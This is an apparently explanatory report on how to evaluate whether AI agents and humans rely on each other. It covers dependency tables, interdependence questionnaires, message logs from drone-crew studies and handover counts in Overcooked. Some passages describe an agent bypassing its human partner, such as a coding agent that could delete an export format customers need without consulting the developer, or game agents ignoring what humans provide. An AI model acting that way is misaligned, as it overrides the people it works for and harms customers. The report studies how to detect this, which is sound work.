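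The team won with 52 points out of 60, and the second-place team scored 39. This doesn't show that the table was the reason, since the teams differed in many other ways, and Johnson and colleagues accept that a creative designer could have built the same tools without it. Measuring teamwork by counting events can understate the importance of rare ones. The operator gave 99% of arm commands by dragging a virtual arm on the screen and controlled individual joints for the other 1%, but three of the five hose runs would have failed without that 1%.

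### A coding agent and a developer prepare a release

Here is an invented example that uses words instead of the colours. A developer and a coding agent are preparing a new version of an invoicing program. The agent can edit the code, run tests and search the logs of which features customers use. The developer talks to customers and holds the key for publishing a release.

| Subtask, and what it takes | Agent performs | Developer supports | Developer performs | Agent supports | Could the agent proceed alone? |
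|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Fix failing tests:** access to the code, skill at debugging | Can do it | No useful help | Can do it | Saves time | Yes |
| **Write release notes:** knowing what changed and what customers will care about | Unreliable | More reliable | Can do it | Saves time | Yes, but it may leave out something important |
| **Remove an old export format:** editing code, knowing who still needs the format | Lacks some knowledge | Necessary | Can do it | Saves time | Nothing stops it, but it would be guessing |
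| **Publish the release:** uploading files, the key, authority to approve | Lacks the key | Necessary | Can do it | Saves time | No |

An agent that fixes the tests without talking to the developer has done nothing wrong. An agent that asks the developer to publish the release hasn't shown much by asking, because it had no other way to get the release out. An evaluator learns more from the middle two subtasks in the table, where the agent can bypass the developer but the result may suffer if it does.

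Removing the export format is the best test. The agent could delete it in a minute, the tests would still pass, and the logs might show that nobody has used it for months. But the developer may know that two customers need it once a year for their tax returns. The dependency is hard by Johnson and colleagues' definition, because the agent can't do the job competently alone. Still, nothing prevents the agent from going ahead. An evaluator should therefore record whether the agent needs help and, separately, whether it can act without help.

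The reason the agent needs help is also worth recording. It needs help with the export format because it lacks knowledge, and with publishing because it lacks permission. The company could give it the key without making it any more capable. Johnson and colleagues likewise treat rules about who may do what as a reason for a relationship, separate from a lack of capacity. People may want to keep some of these rules even when an agent could do the work. Choudhuri and colleagues point out that humans can take ownership of work and answer for it, while AI may not be able to. The Microsoft employees they surveyed disagreed about whether AI should own outcomes.

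The last step is to work out what the parties need from each other. For the export format, the developer needs to see that the agent plans to remove it and why, and to be able to count on the agent asking first. The developer's answer must decide whether the format stays, even if it arrives after the agent has started. The agent needs a way to get the developer's attention, access to what the developer knows about customers, and some idea of when an answer will come, so that it can do other work in the meantime. For publishing, the developer needs to see the test results and the exact files, trust that the files won't change after approval, and be able to stop the upload.

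These requirements are worth checking before anyone scores the agent. If the company's software doesn't let the agent ask questions during a job, deleting the format without asking may only reflect a fault in the software.

The division of work also affects how many dependencies there are between the agent and the developer. Raveendran, Silvestri and Gulati (2020), in *The Role of Interdependence in the Micro-Foundations of Organization Design*, explain that managers traditionally grouped closely connected subtasks into one job so that one person could deal with the connections. A company does the same when it assigns an agent the code, the tests and the release notes. The notes still depend on the code, but that dependency is now within the agent's job rather than between the agent and the developer.

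### Why two analysts may draw different maps

Filling in a table like this takes judgement. One analyst may treat the release notes as a single subtask and rate the agent unreliable. Another may split them into listing the changes, which the agent can do, and choosing which ones to highlight, which it lacks the knowledge to do. The choice between "can do it" and "unreliable" also depends on how many mistakes the analyst will accept. Running the agent alone on each subtask replaces some of this judgement with evidence, and having a second analyst fill in the table independently helps identify uncertain ratings. In a game with fully specified rules, a program can find some dependencies by matching what one action produces to what another needs.

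Even an accurate table describes only opportunities to help. "Saves time" in the last row means that the agent could help the developer prepare the upload, but it may never offer to. The ratings also go out of date. Johnson and colleagues stress that the table has to change with the design. Their operator could recognise the hose only because the team had already built a video link. If the company lets the coding agent read customers' support requests next month, the developer's help with the export format may go from necessary to merely useful. Each rating therefore needs a date and a record of the agent's version, tools and permissions at the time.

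Some dependencies appear only after work begins. Raveendran and colleagues argue that the traditional approach assumed managers understood a task before anyone started it, whereas workers now often discover and redefine their tasks as they go. Halfway through the release, the developer might learn of a new tax rule that affects every invoice, and no table drawn up on the first day would include it. The table then needs updating before the analyst scores the run. Someone who hasn't seen the agent's actions should update it, because anyone who has seen them can easily decide that whatever the agent ignored didn't matter.

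## Ask the people and record who informs whom

The easiest way to gather evidence of whether a human and an agent helped each other is to ask the people who worked with the agent and read the log of who told whom what. Neither requires an experiment, so researchers can do both during ordinary work.

### A questionnaire about one situation

To answer the Situational Interdependence Scale, a person thinks of one event, such as dividing up work with a colleague, and responds to 30 items about it. Gerpott, Balliet and colleagues (2018), in *How do people think about interdependence?*, based the scale on interdependence theory, which compares situations along six dimensions. They wrote 242 items, cut them to 72 with ratings from ten experts, then tested and revised them in four studies of about 300 people each. The final scale has six items for each of five dimensions, such as these:

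- **Mutual dependence:** "We need each other to get our best outcome in this situation."
- **Power:** "Who has the most impact on what happens in this situation?"
- **Conflict:** "Our preferred outcomes in this situation are conflicting."
- **Future interdependence:** "How we behave now will have consequences for future outcomes."
- **Information certainty:** "We both know what the other wants."

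Half the items in each set describe the low end of the dimension, so people who agree with one half should disagree with the other. This did not hold for the sixth dimension, coordination, which is the extent to which people can do better by adjusting to what the other person is doing. People who agreed with the high-coordination items also tended to agree with the low-coordination items, with correlations of 0.24 and 0.34 in the first two studies. The items also overlapped with mutual dependence, and the experts had trouble sorting them, so Gerpott and colleagues dropped the dimension.

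People may still be able to perceive coordination despite this result. The power items also failed the check at first, with correlations of 0.30 and 0.38. When Gerpott and colleagues instead asked who had more or less power, the correlation became negative, as it should be (−0.81). They didn't try a new format for coordination.

The gap matters for AI agents because coordination is the dimension closest to responsiveness. People in both the onion kitchen and the dishwashing kitchen could truthfully agree that each cook's actions affect the other, so the scale might not show that only the onion kitchen gives the agent a reason to react.

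The evidence for the five remaining dimensions is stronger. Gerpott and colleagues asked 514 people to describe a situation that was high or low on one of them. Scores on the matching items differed by 2.1 to 2.8 standard deviations between the high and low situations. Six trained raters then read the descriptions, and their average ratings correlated with the participants' own ratings at 0.29 to 0.61. Outsiders therefore partly agreed with the participants, though they relied on the participants' accounts of what happened.

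Any questionnaire that people answer afterwards has the weakness of relying on their memory. In *Interdependence and cooperation in daily life*, Columbus, Molho and colleagues instead had 139 romantic couples report on situations in the course of daily life. Similarly, people who work with an agent could answer two or three questions after each job.

### Needing and being needed

A journalist who writes articles from an agent's transcripts needs the agent, but the agent doesn't need the journalist to transcribe an interview. A survey item such as "we depend on each other" doesn't record who depends on whom. *Evaluating Interdependence in Workgroups*, by Griffin, Somaraju and colleagues, traces the usual solution to Kiggundu, who in 1981 separated received interdependence (how much a job requires work from others) from initiated interdependence (how much other jobs require its work). A later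 item for initiated interdependence reads "Unless my job gets done, other jobs cannot be completed." Pearce and Gregersen's measure covers jobs with both kinds of interdependence.

The human's initiated interdependence is the first thing to check if you suspect that an agent bypasses people, but it is also where self-reports are weakest. The journalist knows whether the transcripts were necessary, but a developer who sends an agent notes about customers can only guess whether the agent needed them.

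Griffin and colleagues propose treating the answers as a network. Each person, agent or task is a node, and a link connects a party to one it depends on. The researcher first has to define a link, for instance as "cannot start without a file from". The data can come from questionnaires, observed behaviour or expert judgement. To compare teams, Griffin and colleagues divide scores by the highest theoretically possible score, not by the spread of scores in the sample, which differs from study to study.

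Suppose three people and an agent work on a grant application. All three people wait for the agent's budget, and the agent waits for figures from one of them. If we count links, the agent scores 1/3 for its dependence on its teammates, and they score 3/3 for their dependence on it. The network also shows that the agent and the person who supplies the figures depend on each other, while the other two only receive work from it. With one human and one agent, a network adds little to the two questions used to build it.

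### Questions that need new wording

Participants in Gerpott and colleagues' studies described situations with partners, friends, relatives, colleagues and strangers, so the published results don't show how the scale works when "the other" is a machine. Some items need only a new noun, such as "Unless my job gets done", which works for an agent if the rest of the item names the agent's job. Other items assume that the other party has wishes. A conflict item could instead ask whether the agent worked toward a different result from the one the person wanted. An information certainty item could say "I could tell what the agent was trying to do", which avoids asking what the agent wants.

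Future interdependence needs separate measures for the agent and the person, because an agent that keeps no memory between sessions will behave the same next week whatever happens today, but the person may not. In the original studies, future interdependence and mutual dependence correlated at 0.72, perhaps because people usually depend most on those they will meet again, which may not be true of an agent. Changing only the format moved the power items' correlation from positive to strongly negative, so a reworded scale needs its own test before its scores are compared with the published ones.

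### Information pushed and information pulled

A message log provides evidence that doesn't rely on anyone's opinion. Team researchers distinguish pushing information (giving it before anyone asks) from pulling it (asking for it). *Team Coordination of Team Situation Awareness in Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2019) equates effective communication in a simulated drone crew with each member anticipating what the others need and pushing it, so that they don't have to pull it.

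Status updates, suggestions and plans usually count as pushing, and inquiries and repeated requests as pulling. To measure anticipation, a researcher also has to know what each party needed. If a human needed ten facts from an agent during a job, and the agent sent seven before being asked, it anticipated 70% of them. An agent that sent 200 updates containing only two of those facts would have anticipated 20%, despite pushing far more. Pulling isn't always a bad sign, because someone whose screen has just failed has to ask for information.

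### A synthetic pilot in a drone crew

*Synthetic Teammates as Team Players* (Cooke, Demir and McNeese, 2016) used such logs to study an artificial crew member. In missions of up to 40 minutes, three people at separate consoles fly a simulated drone and talk only by text chat. The navigator sends details of the next target. The pilot and the photographer agree on a height and speed, then the photographer takes the picture and reports whether it is good.

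Cooke and colleagues ran an experiment in which all 20 crews had a human pilot in another room, but they told the navigators and photographers in ten crews that the pilot was a computer. These participants liked working with the pilot more and reported a lower workload by the last mission, although the crews scored about the same. Their crews made 696 suggestions, against 511 in the others. Cooke and colleagues suspect the extra suggestions came from a need to control the automation, but crews varied so much that the difference could easily be chance. The ratings are more troubling for anyone who relies on questionnaires, because people rated a human pilot differently when told the pilot was a computer.

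The next experiment used an actual AI pilot, built on ACT-R, a computer model of human cognition. Thirty crews flew five missions each. Ten crews had the AI pilot, ten had an inexperienced human pilot, and ten had an experimenter who flew expertly and followed a script for requesting and sharing information at the right time.

| Average result | Synthetic pilot | Inexperienced human | Scripted expert |
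|---|---|---|---|
| **Crew's score** | 293 | 249 | 398 |
| **Pilot's own score** | 608 | 765 | 854 |
| **Efficiency at each target** | 820 | 866 | 939 |
| **Status updates** | 14.9 | 19.3 | 25.5 |
| **Inquiries, first and last mission** | 5.5, 5.8 | 14.2, 7.4 | 17.9, 12.7 |
| **Repeated requests** | 0.71 | 0.47 | 0.41 |

Judged by crew score alone, the synthetic pilot would have looked as good as a human beginner, since the difference between those two groups was not statistically significant. But the synthetic pilot flew worse, and its crews handled each target less efficiently and volunteered fewer updates.

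In the table, crews with a synthetic pilot made fewer inquiries than the others, but they didn't reduce them with practice as the human crews did, and they repeated requests more often. These counts support a narrower claim than Cooke and colleagues' conclusion that the synthetic crews pulled information more than they pushed it. The expert's crews did best, but the expert also flew better, so it is hard to say how much of that came from the script.

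The experiment also shows that a log's message classifications are more trustworthy than its ratings of teamwork. Two observers agreed well when they classified the messages (0.77 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), but much less when they rated the overall quality of teamwork at each target (0.36).

In *Assessing Communication and Trust in an AI Teammate*, Bhatti, Demir and colleagues found that when conditions got worse, anticipatory pushing and trust both rose in pairs of humans and fell in human-AI pairs. A fall in pushing may therefore be a symptom of lost trust as well as a cause of poor results, and researchers can't distinguish the two using only a log.

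### A busy channel that nobody uses

Counts of pushes and pulls measure what senders do, not whether the recipient responds. In four of the missions with the synthetic pilot, a technical fault stopped it from interacting with its crew, even when the humans sent it clear and timely messages. Cooke and colleagues treated the scores from those missions as missing data. A simple count would still have included each of those messages as information pushed to a teammate.

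More messages don't reliably mean better teamwork. Among the 20 crews in the labelling experiment, those that sent more messages tended to score lower (a correlation of −0.34, which is not statistically significant for so few crews). Those crews may have been talking more because things were going wrong.

Cooke and colleagues' software recorded when someone sent each message and when the recipient read it, which is more useful than just counting messages. In an earlier experiment, the delay between sending and reading averaged 10.5 seconds, and crews with shorter delays scored higher. Cooke and colleagues also calculated a coordination score from three events at each target: the navigator's information (I), the negotiation over height and speed (N), and the photographer's feedback (F).

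coordination score = (F − I) / (F − N)

If the information arrives at 0 seconds, the negotiation starts at 20 and the feedback comes at 60, the score is 60/40, or 1.5. If the negotiation instead starts at 0 and the information arrives at 20, the score is 40/60, or about 0.67. The score measures whether messages came in a workable order, but a pilot who ignored the navigator could still get 1.5.

For a language-model agent, "read" may mean only that the software added the message to the model's input, so a log should also include what the agent did next. But an agent that follows a suggestion might have done the same thing without it, so finding out whether the message made a difference requires changing the message.

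### Idle time and shares of the work

Researchers who study people working with robots call smooth joint work fluent, and measure it by timing both parties. They record how long the human and the robot are each idle, how long both are active at once, and the delay between one finishing a step and the other starting the next. The delay is negative if the second party starts before the first finishes. If a human spends 150 seconds of a ten-minute session waiting, human idle time is 25%.

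Measuring idle time would reveal the kitchen where the human stands by the wall, but would miss one where the human keeps putting onions on a counter and the agent never picks them up, because both cooks are always busy. A good team can also have a lot of idle time, since cooks may have nothing to do while soup is cooking. Recording the reason for each wait helps, because waiting for the agent's output is evidence that the human depends on the agent, whereas having no job at all suggests that the agent has taken over.

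Contribution shares have a similar problem. Each party's share of the soups, actions or lines of code measures work, not reliance. The translator and the agent who each translate 100 unrelated product descriptions have equal shares but don't need each other. In the invoicing example, the agent could write every line of the release, leaving the developer with a share of zero, even if only the developer's warning stopped the agent from removing a format that customers needed. Johnson and colleagues describe a real case, in which the robot operator's rarest commands saved most of the hose runs.

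### Recent studies and the question of who adapted

Language models can now do much of the classifying that human observers did in the drone studies. *Evaluating Generative Models as Interactive Emergent Representations of Human-Like Collaborative Behavior* (Shaji, Hassan and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple game in which people and language-model agents matched the colours of boxes. Each player started with only one type of tool, so nobody could finish alone. Other language models then searched the records for five behaviours: taking the partner's perspective, planning around the partner, reflecting on one's own thinking, reasoning about what the partner believes, and asking for clarification. These models' agreement with human annotators ranged from fair to substantial.

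The agents showed these behaviours without specific training, and participants reported positive experiences. They liked that the agents took initiative and put their plans into words, but wanted faster responses. Written plans make it practical to code far more play than people could read. But an agent can write "my partner has the axe, so I'll wait for wood" and then wander off, so researchers should count a plan only if the agent's next actions match it.

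Satisfaction and success don't show who made the collaboration work. People who learn an agent's habits may feel that it understands them better each day, even if only they have changed. In the drone experiment, Cooke and colleagues gave participants templates for writing to the synthetic pilot because it couldn't handle the full range of ordinary language. One template required the navigator to give the target's name, type, speed limits, height limits and radius in separate sentences within one message. The participants did all of the adapting, much of it before the first mission.

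Few studies are designed to measure whether humans and agents adapt to each other. In *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration*, Moghaddam and Alipour (2026) review 50 works and find mutual adaptation in seven, adaptation in one direction in 20, and none in the remaining 23, which used single-shot designs. Only 11 followed people beyond a single episode. If an agent's policy is fixed and it keeps no memory between sessions, any lasting improvement with practice must come from the human. Otherwise, a researcher can repeat the same situation in the first and last sessions and compare how much each party's actions changed.

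### Pair each question with a record

Questionnaires and logs are more useful together if each question has a matching measure. The questions below are adapted for an AI teammate. Both the questions and their pairings with measures are suggestions that no study has validated.

| Question for the person | Measure from the record | If the rating is high but the measure is low |
|---|---|---|
| **Did the agent need information from you?** | Share of the facts only you had that reached the agent before the step where they mattered, and that its actions then reflected | You may have been sending information that the agent ignored |
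| **Did you need the agent's work to do yours?** | Share of your steps that started from the agent's output | You may have redone the work yourself |
| **Did the agent tell you things before you had to ask?** | Share of the facts you needed that arrived before a request | The agent may have sent many updates but few useful ones |
| **Did the agent adapt to you?** | Change in the agent's actions when the same situation came up again, next to the change in yours | You may have done the adapting |
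| **Did you have a say in what happened?** | Share of your corrections that the agent carried out | You may have approved plans without being able to change them |
| **Could you tell what the agent was about to do?** | Share of its next actions you predicted correctly when the researcher paused the task | You may have been confident but wrong |

A low rating with a high measure can also be informative. If an agent used a developer's notes at every step but the developer felt ignored, the agent may have failed to show that it used them. The developer might then stop writing notes, and the agent would lose information it needs. Researchers should choose the pairs and define what counts as "carried out" or "reflected" before they see the ratings. The people who code the log shouldn't know how the participants answered.

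## Count the handovers in the record of play

Whoever codes a message log has to judge whether the agent used what a person sent it. In a game with fixed rules, a program can do this, because the rules specify what each action needs and what it changes. If a human puts an onion on the counter and the agent picks it up, the agent has used something the human provided. Biswas and colleagues count such handovers in records of Overcooked games to test agents that earlier papers had called cooperative because they earned high rewards.

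### Turn the game into facts

Biswas and colleagues describe the game with a notation based on STRIPS, which Fikes and Nilsson published in 1971 for planning problems. It represents a situation as a set of facts, such as "the counter is empty" or "the soup is ready", and gives each action three lists:

- **Preconditions**, pre(a): facts that must be true before anyone can take action a.
- **Add effects**, add(a): facts that the action makes true.
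- **Delete effects**, del(a): facts that the action makes false.

Biswas and colleagues use these lists to describe a finished game, whereas planning programs normally use them to search for a sequence of actions that leads from initial facts to a goal. An Overcooked record contains positions, objects and button presses. Their software turns each state into the facts that hold in it, and each button press into an action with its three lists. The "interact" button covers about ten actions, such as taking an onion from a dispenser or serving a soup.

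### Follow one onion to the soup

In this invented stretch of play in Counter Circuit, the pot already contains two onions and the human has just fetched a third. The table leaves out the delete effects and the agent's trip to fetch a dish.

| Step | Action | Facts it needs | Facts it makes true |
|---|---|---|---|
| **14** | Human puts the onion on the counter | Human holds the onion, counter is empty | Onion is on the counter, human's hands are free |
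| **17** | Agent picks up the onion | Onion is on the counter, agent's hands are free | Agent holds the onion, counter is empty |
| **23** | Agent puts the onion in the pot | Agent holds the onion, pot has room | Onion is in the pot, agent's hands are free |
| **45** | Agent tips the soup into a dish | Soup is ready, agent holds a dish | Agent holds the soup |
| **52** | Agent serves the soup | Agent holds the soup | Soup is served |

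At step 17, the agent needs the onion to be on the counter, and the human made that true at step 14. Biswas and colleagues call this pair of actions an interdependence, although it runs in only one direction, so "handover" is a clearer name. The human is the giver and the agent is the receiver. Formally, two actions by different parties form a handover if

add(giver's action) ⊆ pre(receiver's later action)

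Read literally, the formula requires every fact that the giver's action made true to be a precondition of the receiver's action. The example would fail this test because the agent doesn't need the human's hands to be free. The pseudocode in Biswas and colleagues' appendix only checks for a precondition that matches one of the partner's earlier effects, which makes more sense.

A handover is constructive if it passes two tests:

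- **Goal-reaching:** the program follows the object through every later action that involves it, and checks whether its final state is part of the goal. The onion passes because it ends up in a served soup.
- **Non-looping:** the giver must not get the object back later in the same state, and the receiver must not have held it in that state before. The onion passes because the human never gets it back and the agent had never held it.

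This onion therefore counts as one constructive handover. The agent also clears the counter by picking it up, and the human can't put down another onion until it does. The human relies on the agent for that space, but clearing it doesn't add to the constructive count because the space doesn't become part of a soup.

Now suppose the agent picks up the onion and puts it straight back, and the human takes it. The record contains two handovers, and both are loops. The handover to the agent is a loop because the human gets the onion back unchanged, and the handover back is a loop because the human has held the onion before. The constructive score is zero, even if the human then cooks the onion and serves the soup. Without this rule, two cooks could get a high count by repeatedly passing one onion back and forth. In *Beyond Partner Diversity* (2026), a training bonus for every handover may have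 trapped some agents in such exchanges.

The rule can also exclude useful handovers. If the human puts the same onion down again and the agent finally cooks it, that handover still counts as a loop because the agent had already held the onion.

### Count the attempts as well

A trigger is an action that could provide what a teammate's action needs, such as leaving an onion where the agent can reach it. The trigger rate is how often the agent's partner does this, and the non-acceptance rate is the share of those triggers that the agent doesn't take up. If a human completes 20 subtasks, 10 of which leave an object on a counter, and the agent uses 3 of those objects, the trigger rate is 50% and the non-acceptance rate is 70%. Biswas and colleagues don't clearly explain what the trigger rate is a percentage of, so this example follows their notation, which refers to total subtasks.

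### Four agents and four kinds of partner

The four agents date from 2021 to 2023. All of them trained with a population of simulated partners, mainly for task reward.

- **FCP** (fictitious co-play), from *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (2021), practises with partners saved at different stages of their own training.
- **MEP** (maximum entropy population-based training) adds a reward for variety among the partners, and gives the agent more practice with those it works with badly.
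- **HSP** (hidden-utility self-play) uses partners with preferences of their own, which come from extra rewards for particular events in the kitchen.
- **COLE** (cooperative open-ended learning) keeps adding new strategies to the population, each trained to work with the existing ones that are hardest to cooperate with. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Tackling Cooperative Incompatibility for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination*, had 130 people compare it with other agents, and they tended to prefer it.

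Biswas and colleagues tested the agents in Counter Circuit, where cooperation is optional, and Forced Coordination, where it is required. The partners were a script, a copy of the agent, a learned model of human play, and university students. According to the appendix, each student played a practice round and then 16 rounds, each with a different trained partner.

The script gave the agents the most direct chance to join in by repeatedly putting onions on the central counter in Counter Circuit for them to cook. Over 50 runs, COLE's team averaged 36 points and 0.60 constructive handovers, and MEP's averaged 43.33 points and 0.83. COLE left 89% of the triggers unused and MEP left 76%. HSP and FCP left all of them unused, and their teams served no soup. Their constructive count of zero adds no information, since a handover can't reach the goal if nobody serves a soup.

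For comparison, Biswas and colleagues give the number of constructive handovers expected if both cooks had followed the passing routine: 4.425 for COLE, 6.59 for MEP, and zero for the other two agents. A fixed routine should produce the same number whichever agent it replaces, so these numbers seem to depend on how many soups each team served. That makes them a poor upper limit.

When each agent played with its own copy in Counter Circuit, COLE and HSP both earned 120 points, or six soups. COLE's team made 10.23 constructive handovers and HSP's made 1.82. Passing every onion across the counter would have taken 18 handovers. This is the study's clearest evidence that teams can earn equal rewards by working very differently, because the task and score were the same and no human was there to make up for a weak partner.

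More handovers did not always mean a higher score. With the learned human model in the same kitchen, HSP scored 160 points with 4.5 constructive handovers, while COLE scored 100 with 7.52. Passing helps only if both cooks do it well, and a team with few handovers may work well side by side.

### What happened with people

The table below shows the average results with human partners. "Unused" is the share of the human's triggers that the agent didn't accept.

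| Agent | Optional: reward | Constructive handovers | Unused | Required: reward | Constructive handovers | Unused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **COLE** | 76.21 | 1.89 | 70.05% | 56.87 | 11.37 | 38.34% |
| **MEP** | 50.00 | 0.92 | 82.39% | 44.10 | 8.69 | 39.82% |
| **HSP** | 41.11 | 1.38 | 80.85% | 60.55 | 12.05 | 40.58% |
| **FCP** | 22.55 | 0.97 | 98.41% | 35.34 | 7.06 | 36.84% |

In the kitchen where cooperation was optional, the agents left about 70 to 98% of the human's triggers unused, compared with 37 to 41% in the kitchen where it was required. The correlation between reward and constructive handovers was only 0.19 when cooperation was optional, compared with 0.81 when it was required. Biswas and colleagues conclude that reward reliably indicates cooperation only if the task requires cooperation.

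The correlation is high largely because counting handovers in this kitchen is nearly the same as counting soups. Each soup in Forced Coordination earns 20 points and takes four handovers (three onions and a dish), so the number of handovers should be about a fifth of the reward. Dividing the four rewards in the table by five gives 11.37, 8.82, 12.11 and 7.07, which almost exactly match the counts.

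In the optional kitchen, teams that serve more soups have more chances to pass something, so handovers per soup are a fairer comparison than total handovers. COLE's teams made more handovers in total than FCP's, but about 0.5 per soup compared with FCP's 0.9. FCP's teams had the lowest reward and used almost none of the human's triggers, so many of their handovers probably went from the agent to the human.

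Researchers should report handovers to the agent separately from handovers to the human, because a combined count can hide bypassing. An agent that keeps supplying onions while ignoring everything the human provides can still produce many constructive handovers. By the STRIPS definition, a handover can also happen through the pot, if one cook adds the last onion and the other collects the soup. A human who takes over serving could therefore raise the count while the agent behaves exactly as before. In the human-AI Overcooked games of *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (2026), people became more inclined to serve the dishes than to put onions in the pot, with no visible change in the team's performance.

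The students' ratings were more favourable than the record. In the optional kitchen, they gave an average of 3.33 out of 5 to the statement "My partner responded to my attempts to work with them", which is significantly above the neutral 3. The significance test probably overstates the certainty, because the 169 ratings include several from each student. The students may have felt that the agent responded when it stepped aside or got on with useful work, neither of which involves a handover.

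### Errors in the published numbers

The study has several inconsistencies. Biswas and colleagues refer to user-study results from 36 participants, but five of them took part in a pilot, leaving 31 in the final sample. MEP's constructive count with the scripted partner is 0.83 in the table and 1.83 in the text. Its constructive counts with its own copy and with the learned human model are identical in each kitchen (1.05 in one and 29.5 in the other), which looks like a copying mistake. Biswas and colleagues write that MEP earned the highest reward with the learned model in the optional kitchen, but HSP's was higher. They also write that non-constructive handovers always outnumbered constructive ones in optional-kitchen self-play, but COLE had 6.58 non-constructive and 10.23 constructive.

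COLE's 200 points in self-play in Forced Coordination correspond to ten soups, which require 40 handovers, but the constructive count is 30.43. This may be because the loop rule discarded some handovers that the soups needed.

These problems don't account for the large gap between COLE and HSP in self-play, or the high non-acceptance rates in the optional kitchen. But the tables report averages without a measure of spread, so readers can conclude very little from small differences between agents, such as 0.92 and 0.97 handovers.

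### A handover is not proof of need

A precondition shows that one action needed the onion on the counter, but not that the team needed that action. In Counter Circuit, the agent could have fetched an onion from the dispenser, perhaps a few steps later, and served the same number of soups. The human's onion might even have been further away than the dispenser. The count shows that the agent used the human's work, but not how much worse the result would have been without it.

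A handover also doesn't show that the agent reacted to the human. An agent that always checks the same spot on the counter will pick up onions as reliably as one that watches its partner. The record contains only one version of each game, so it can't show what either agent would have done if the human had put the onion somewhere else.

### An onion on the counter is not always an offer

A human may put down an onion to carry a finished soup, intending to come back for it. If the agent leaves the onion alone, the program records a trigger that the agent failed to accept. If the agent takes it, the program may record a constructive handover, although the human now has to fetch another onion. An earlier version of the same study contains direct evidence that such cases matter. In games with COLE, the human model often put a soup on the counter and picked it up again itself. Most of its pickups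 did not involve anything its partner had left.

The agent may also have a good reason not to take a real offer, for instance if both pots are full or it is already carrying a dish. In Forced Coordination, nobody can make soup without handovers, yet agents left nearly 40% of triggers unused, probably in part because some of the objects were surplus. In the kitchen where handovers are optional, the amount by which the unused share exceeds 40% is therefore more informative than the full 70 to 98%, though the kitchens differ too much for a simple subtraction.

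A better count would include only objects that the agent could reach and use at the time, and would exclude those that their owner soon took back. In a user study, researchers could also show participants replays of a few moments and ask why they put an object down.

### Cooperation without handovers

Biswas and colleagues deliberately measure only sequential and reciprocal work, so pooled work scores zero. Two cooks who each make three soups in separate corners have no handovers, even if they agreed on this division and it is the fastest way to work.

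Counting handovers also misses when an agent keeps out of the way. According to *Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), narrow passages make movement conflicts frequent in Counter Circuit. An agent that waits at a corner to let the human carry a soup past is responding to the human and helping the team. But it passes nothing, so it gets the same score as an agent that walks into the human throughout the game. A low count therefore indicates that few objects were exchanged, and researchers need other evidence before calling the agent unresponsive.

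### Agents may freeze in unfamiliar kitchens

An agent can also leave an onion untouched because its training never included a similar situation. Gessler and colleagues tested this explanation in the original Overcooked layouts. They trained ten agents separately in ordinary self-play and compared how well each played with a copy of itself and with the other nine. They then trained another ten agents whose practice games started from a much wider range of situations. They collected these situations by repeatedly pairing the agents and saving every tenth state from the resulting games. Each agent still trained only with itself, so no two agents could develop a shared routine.

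| Layout | Training | Score with own copy | Score with other agents | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Forced Coordination** | Ordinary | 199 | 138 | 61 |
| **Forced Coordination** | Wider range of states | 200 | 193 | 8 |
| **Counter Circuit** | Ordinary | 163 | 59 | 104 |
| **Counter Circuit** | Wider range of states | 184 | 140 | 44 |

The wider range of situations removed most of the gap in both kitchens, so Gessler and colleagues attribute it more to unfamiliar states than to incompatible ways of cooperating. They also played with the agents that Carroll and colleagues had released online. When a person put plates on several counters, the agents stood in a corner or kept picking up and putting down the same onion.

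This weakens the claim that agents "reject" cooperation. HSP and FCP served nothing with the scripted partner, which looks more like a breakdown than a decision to work alone. Gessler and colleagues' experiment in these kitchens offers a likely explanation, but it used self-play agents. The four agents that Biswas and colleagues studied trained with varied partners, which should have exposed them to more situations, so the explanation may not apply to them.

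The record can help distinguish an agent that bypasses the human from one that gets stuck. If the agent leaves the human's onion, fetches its own and serves a soup, it has bypassed the human. If it leaves the onion and stops making progress, it has probably got stuck. Wider training may fix an agent that gets stuck, but an agent that works well alone may need a reason to use what the human provides.

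### Take the count to another task

Biswas and colleagues' software separates the description of the task from the analysis, so other researchers can reuse the analysis. For a new task, they have to supply a list of relevant facts, a way to detect those facts in the record, and a translation of each action into preconditions and effects. They also have to define the goal, and to track individual objects so that the program can distinguish a returned onion from a new one.

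The appendix describes a search-and-rescue example but reports no trials of it. Firefighters and nurses search a burning house, and the team gets 10 points for each victim it treats. A firefighter who finds a victim makes the fact "victim's location is known" true, and a nurse can go to the victim only once it is true. The method can therefore count handovers of information as well as objects, if the log records who discovered what.

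Fire is harder to describe as a precondition because it slows treatment without preventing it. A nurse with a medical kit can treat a victim in 20 timesteps, or 100 if the room is on fire. Biswas and colleagues therefore make "the fire is out" a precondition of fast treatment. An analyst can capture a soft dependency this way, but has to know about it beforehand and decide how large a difference in speed justifies a separate action.

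The loop rule also needs correcting. Suppose a nurse hands a medical kit to a police officer to free up space, then takes it back and uses it to treat a victim. The exchange was useful, but the rule counts it as a loop because the kit returned to the nurse unchanged. Biswas and colleagues suggest labelling the kit "passed temporarily". To apply that label, the program needs the nurse's reason for handing over the kit, but the record may include only the handover itself.

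Document editing makes these choices harder still. For example, a charity's finance officer and a language-model agent might write an annual report together. The officer provides this year's spending figures, a warning that one donor wants to stay anonymous, and three comments on the draft. The agent uses the figures, leaves out the donor's name and acts on one comment, and all these changes remain in the published report. Two of the five triggers go unused, so the non-acceptance rate is 40%.

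The constructive count depends on how the evaluator describes the goal. If the program searches the final report for the officer's contributions, it finds the figures and the comment and counts two. It misses the warning, because the warning's effect was to keep the donor's name out of the report. The count is three only if the evaluator included "the report does not name the donor" in the goal.

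Preconditions are less strict here too. In Overcooked, an agent can't pick up an onion that isn't there, but here it could write the finance section from last year's figures without opening the spreadsheet. The evaluator therefore needs to define the action as "write the section with this year's figures" and check both the file log and the numbers. Revision also complicates the count, because good editing often involves sending the same paragraph back and forth. If the paragraph's state is just "draft", every exchange counts as a loop, but if the state includes the exact wording, replacing one harmless phrase with another counts as progress.

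### These agents are not today's language models

FCP, MEP, HSP and COLE are game-playing agents trained by reinforcement learning, and they could not exchange messages with their partners. Their non-acceptance rates are not reliable evidence about current language-model agents, which can ask a person what an onion on the counter is for.

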